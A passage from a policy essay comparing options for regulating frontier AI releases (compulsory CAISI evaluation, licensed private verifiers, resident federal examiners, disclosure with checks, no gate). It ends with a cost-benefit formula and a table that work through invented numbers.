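OpenAI would make the testing compulsory but give CAISI no veto. Its blueprint for a federal law, published on 2 June 2026, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

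There are good reasons for this design. CAISI is small, and an inexperienced agency could mistakenly refuse a useful model and keep it from millions of people. No single official could keep a company from its customers, an aim Khan accepts as legitimate. Publication would make it embarrassing to ignore a warning. The Energy Secretary similarly has to answer the nuclear safety board in public. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI again called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

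Khan replies that this is closer to advice than to a power to block release. She thinks disclosure and liability would work well enough for most risks but not for the worst ones, because a published warning does not prevent a release and a lawsuit after a biological attack cannot undo the deaths. The deadline rule makes this worse, because developers would get automatic permission when CAISI ran late, so the evaluation would bind them least when CAISI was busiest. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead.

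She also worries that state rules could disappear years before CAISI is ready to replace them. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Congress could do that in a day, but there is no agreed method yet for measuring loss of control or progress towards self-improving AI. The MONITOR Act and the two rival House bills avoid this gap between state and federal rules because none of them would override stronger state laws.

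### Private verifiers under public oversight

If the government cannot hire enough experts, it could license private regulators. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this argument in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide the outcomes it wanted, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Competition would reward regulators that found better or cheaper ways to check a model. The government would have to judge the regulators' results, but would not have to invent every test itself.

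Sexton also sees a political advantage in private verifiers, because they are further from the White House than a federal agency is. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would use them. Under the version Sexton examined, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill would not require anyone to decide before release whether the model should be released. The MONITOR Act also relies on private verifiers, but combines them with required approval.

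Verifiers could compete on leniency, because a developer that can choose its verifier will prefer one that asks few questions. Gujarat's factories show how unreliable reports can become under that arrangement. Defenders can answer that a lenient verifier would lose its licence, but this would happen only if the government noticed the leniency.

When disasters are rare, the government could hardly tell a strict verifier from a lenient one by their results. Suppose that each client of the strict verifier has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, and each client of the lenient one has a 1% chance. After ten client-years, the strict verifier has a 99% chance of a clean record and the lenient one still has a 90% chance. The government would have to inspect their work and repeat some of their tests, and would need many of the experts it had hoped to do without.

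The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) would therefore start with government examiners and bring in private verifiers only when there is a market "that can resist capture". Khan points out that the federal government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many for officials to assess. There are about five frontier developers, so she argues that officials might manage the work themselves, and probably sooner than they could build a new profession. She accepts that a mix of officials and private assessors may make sense if the number of models and internal deployments grows.

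Companies are already creating such a market without a licensing law. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that signatories to the White House accord have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If a licensing body is created later, the auditors may already have established habits and client relationships.

### Examiners inside the company

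*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy paper, proposes putting federal examiners inside the leading developers while the developers build their models. It compares these examiners with the officials who oversee large banks and nuclear plants, and with the Pentagon staff who work in weapons factories.

The examiners would enforce a common hazard scale. Nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs already have such levels, each with its own required safeguards. Federal agencies would publish levels for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Riskier models would need stronger protections. Companies that supplied AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would also be liable if they knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings.

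Resident examiners could ask for repairs while a model was still in development, and would also see models that a company used only internally.

The paper gives the examiners full access but does not say they could block a release. If a developer rejected their advice on the last day, the examiners would be in a similar position to METR, except that they would have a legal right to be there and could cite a set of required safeguards. An examiner who spends years in one company may also start to think like its staff.

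ARI's scenario partly addresses that second problem. In it, an imaginary developer called Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before using a new model internally. The resident examiners already know the model, but a separate team from a national laboratory tests it. Each specialist on that team tests for one kind of risk at every developer, so a biologist, for example, can compare Unicorn's model with its competitors' and has less reason to grow attached to any one company.

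The draft SAFE AI Act, from two House Democrats and one Republican, would give the Commerce Secretary the missing power to block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal or external deployment. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. If the length of task that models can manage continued to double every 3.6 months, the rate METR reports, it would grow 32-fold in that time. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

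### Disclosure with government checks

Supporters of disclosure think it is too early to choose a permanent system. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes the dilemma governments face. Regulating before they understand the risks may leave them stuck with rules that do not work, but people may be harmed while they wait for better evidence.

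The report would make companies produce the evidence. Developers know most about their models, so they would design their own precautions and publish the reasons for them, while public bodies would check what they say. California's SB 53 follows this approach. Singer and colleagues don't consider it a permanent solution. They want California to improve its ability to evaluate models, collect better information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

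This is a strong argument against fixing detailed safety standards now, but a weaker one against a power to stop a release, because a regulator could have an emergency veto and still leave developers free to choose their methods. Disclosure may also produce poorer evidence than its supporters hope. If Carpenter and Ezell are right that regulators get comparable tests largely because companies need their approval, a government without that power may receive reports that each use a different method. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that outsiders still lacked reliable ways to check developers' claims.

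Other campaigners think the evidence is already sufficient. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause called for compulsory independent audits and binding standards set by the government. They cited the summer's incidents with AI agents and several whistleblowers' accounts.

One of the Carnegie report's authors has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the California office that receives developers' risk summaries, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. All three finished their work on the report before they moved, and its argument has to be judged on its merits.

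### The case against any gate

Many people in the industry don't want any review that could block a release. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that founders and investors at a San Francisco technology event in October welcomed the White House's hands-off approach. The September accord, which Duball calls self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, continued that approach.

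One objection to review is that it protects large companies from smaller competitors. A developer with billions in revenue can employ a department to write safety cases, but a start-up about to train its first frontier model may not be able to. Khan calls the required audits and evaluations a tollbooth, and says the effect depends on where the government sets the threshold and who pays. A start-up that can afford a frontier training run can probably afford a safety case, so a high threshold would remove much of the problem. Delay is harder to fix, because a company with one product loses all its income while it waits for the review.

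The libertarian Cato Institute has a different complaint. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues for a single federal law because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. This argument concerns the number of regulators, and a federal requirement for regulator acceptance could satisfy it.

Other critics prefer to rely on the courts, because a company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful even if it needs no one's permission to proceed. Carpenter and Ezell reply that many industries have both approval and lawsuits, so there is no need to choose between them. Liability also works badly when a disaster costs more than the company is worth, because the company cannot pay for all the harm.

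Foreign competition is a more serious difficulty. Requiring approval in the United States would delay American models while Chinese developers continued to publish theirs. Sexton's rule would cover any developer that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, but it could not stop people from downloading weights published abroad, which trail the leading closed models by only months. If only release required approval, American developers could still continue their research, so the rule would hurt their sales more than their technical progress. Requiring approval for training or internal use would hurt both.

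The objection about political misuse has become stronger under the present system. A president who could delay a model might demand that it answer political questions differently, or punish a company he disliked. Sexton suspects that Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department may have affected the Fable 5 order. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

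Defenders of approval can say that these events happened without an approval law, and that published criteria and a right of appeal would make abuse harder. The unsigned framework would also limit examiners to national security and keep them out of content moderation and business decisions. But the AP report concerns informal pressure on an existing agency, which a statute would not necessarily prevent. A statute would also give people more reason to pressure the agency, because it would have the power of approval.

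### Comparing the options with one formula

Much of this disagreement is about quantities, so it helps to write them down. The value of reviewing one safety case, compared with releasing the model unreviewed, is roughly:

value = *p* × *q* × *f* × *L* − *D* × *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the case is unsound, *q* is the chance that the review finds the fault, and *f* is the chance that someone acts on the finding in time. *L* is the harm that acting in time avoids, *D* is the delay in days, and *c* is what each day of delay costs the developer and its customers.

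The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one case in ten is unsound, that each day of delay costs £1 million, and that an unsound case leads on average to £2 billion of harm, which could be a one-in-50 chance of a £100 billion disaster. If a regulator whose approval is required finds 60% of faults, gets 95% of those fixed and takes 90 days, the review avoids £114 million of harm on average (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.95 × £2 billion). The delay costs £90 million, which leaves a net benefit of £24 million.

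| Arrangement | *q* | *f* | *D* | Value if *L* is £200 million | Value if *L* is £2 billion | Value if *L* is £20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required approval | 0.6 | 0.95 | 90 | −£79 million | £24 million | £1,050 million |
| Evaluation that cannot block | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 | −£25 million | £20 million | £470 million |
| Private verifier, with a government power to block | 0.5 | 0.8 | 30 | −£22 million | £50 million | £770 million |
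| Resident examiners without a veto | 0.7 | 0.6 | 10 | −£2 million | £74 million | £830 million |
| Disclosure with government checks | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | £2 million | £16 million | £160 million |

The ranking depends most on the size of the harm, *L*. With these numbers, disclosure is best if *L* is below about £290 million, resident examiners are best from there to about £5.3 billion, and required approval is best above that. Two people who agree about everything except how bad an AI disaster could be may therefore support different laws. Estimates of that harm differ by far more than a factor of 20, so the debate has understandably been hard to settle.

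Speed matters nearly as much for approval. At £2 billion of harm, approval does better than resident examiners if the regulator can decide within 40 days instead of 90. If the queue lasts a year, approval does £251 million more harm than good.

The weak assumption in the case for resident examiners is that developers would act on 60% of their findings. If developers acted on only 40%, the examiners' value would fall to £46 million, and private verifiers would be worth more. If giving the examiners a veto instead raised the figure from 60% to 90%, it would avoid another £42 million of harm, which would justify the veto if it added less than 42 days of delay.

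If private verifiers were lenient and found one fault in ten instead of one in two, their reviews would cost £14 million more than they saved. The value of OpenAI's deadline rule would also fall, to −£5 million, if CAISI failed to finish half its evaluations, because the chance of finding a fault would halve but the developer would still wait the full 30 days.

Foreign competition reduces *L*, because blocking one model prevents less harm if another model would cause it anyway. If half of the £2 billion in harm would happen regardless, the value of approval falls from £24 million to −£33 million, while resident examiners are still worth £32 million.

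The formula leaves out the cost of wrongly refusing models. If the approving regulator held up 5% of sound cases for another 180 days, the delays would cost an average of about £8 million per case, and approval would be worth no more than disclosure.

It also leaves out the work that developers do because they expect a review, which is central to Carpenter and Ezell's argument for approval. Suppose the prospect of a refusal made developers test more and halved the share of unsound cases to 5%. That alone would avoid £100 million of harm per case. The review itself would then find fewer faults and appear to lose £33 million, but the arrangement as a whole would be worth £67 million. So if a regulator rarely finds faults, its reviews might be useless, or they might be the reason that developers submit few unsound cases.

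The formula also leaves out political misuse, which would be hard to add. A government could gain influence from a veto without using it, if developers changed their models to avoid displeasing the people who would decide on the next release.
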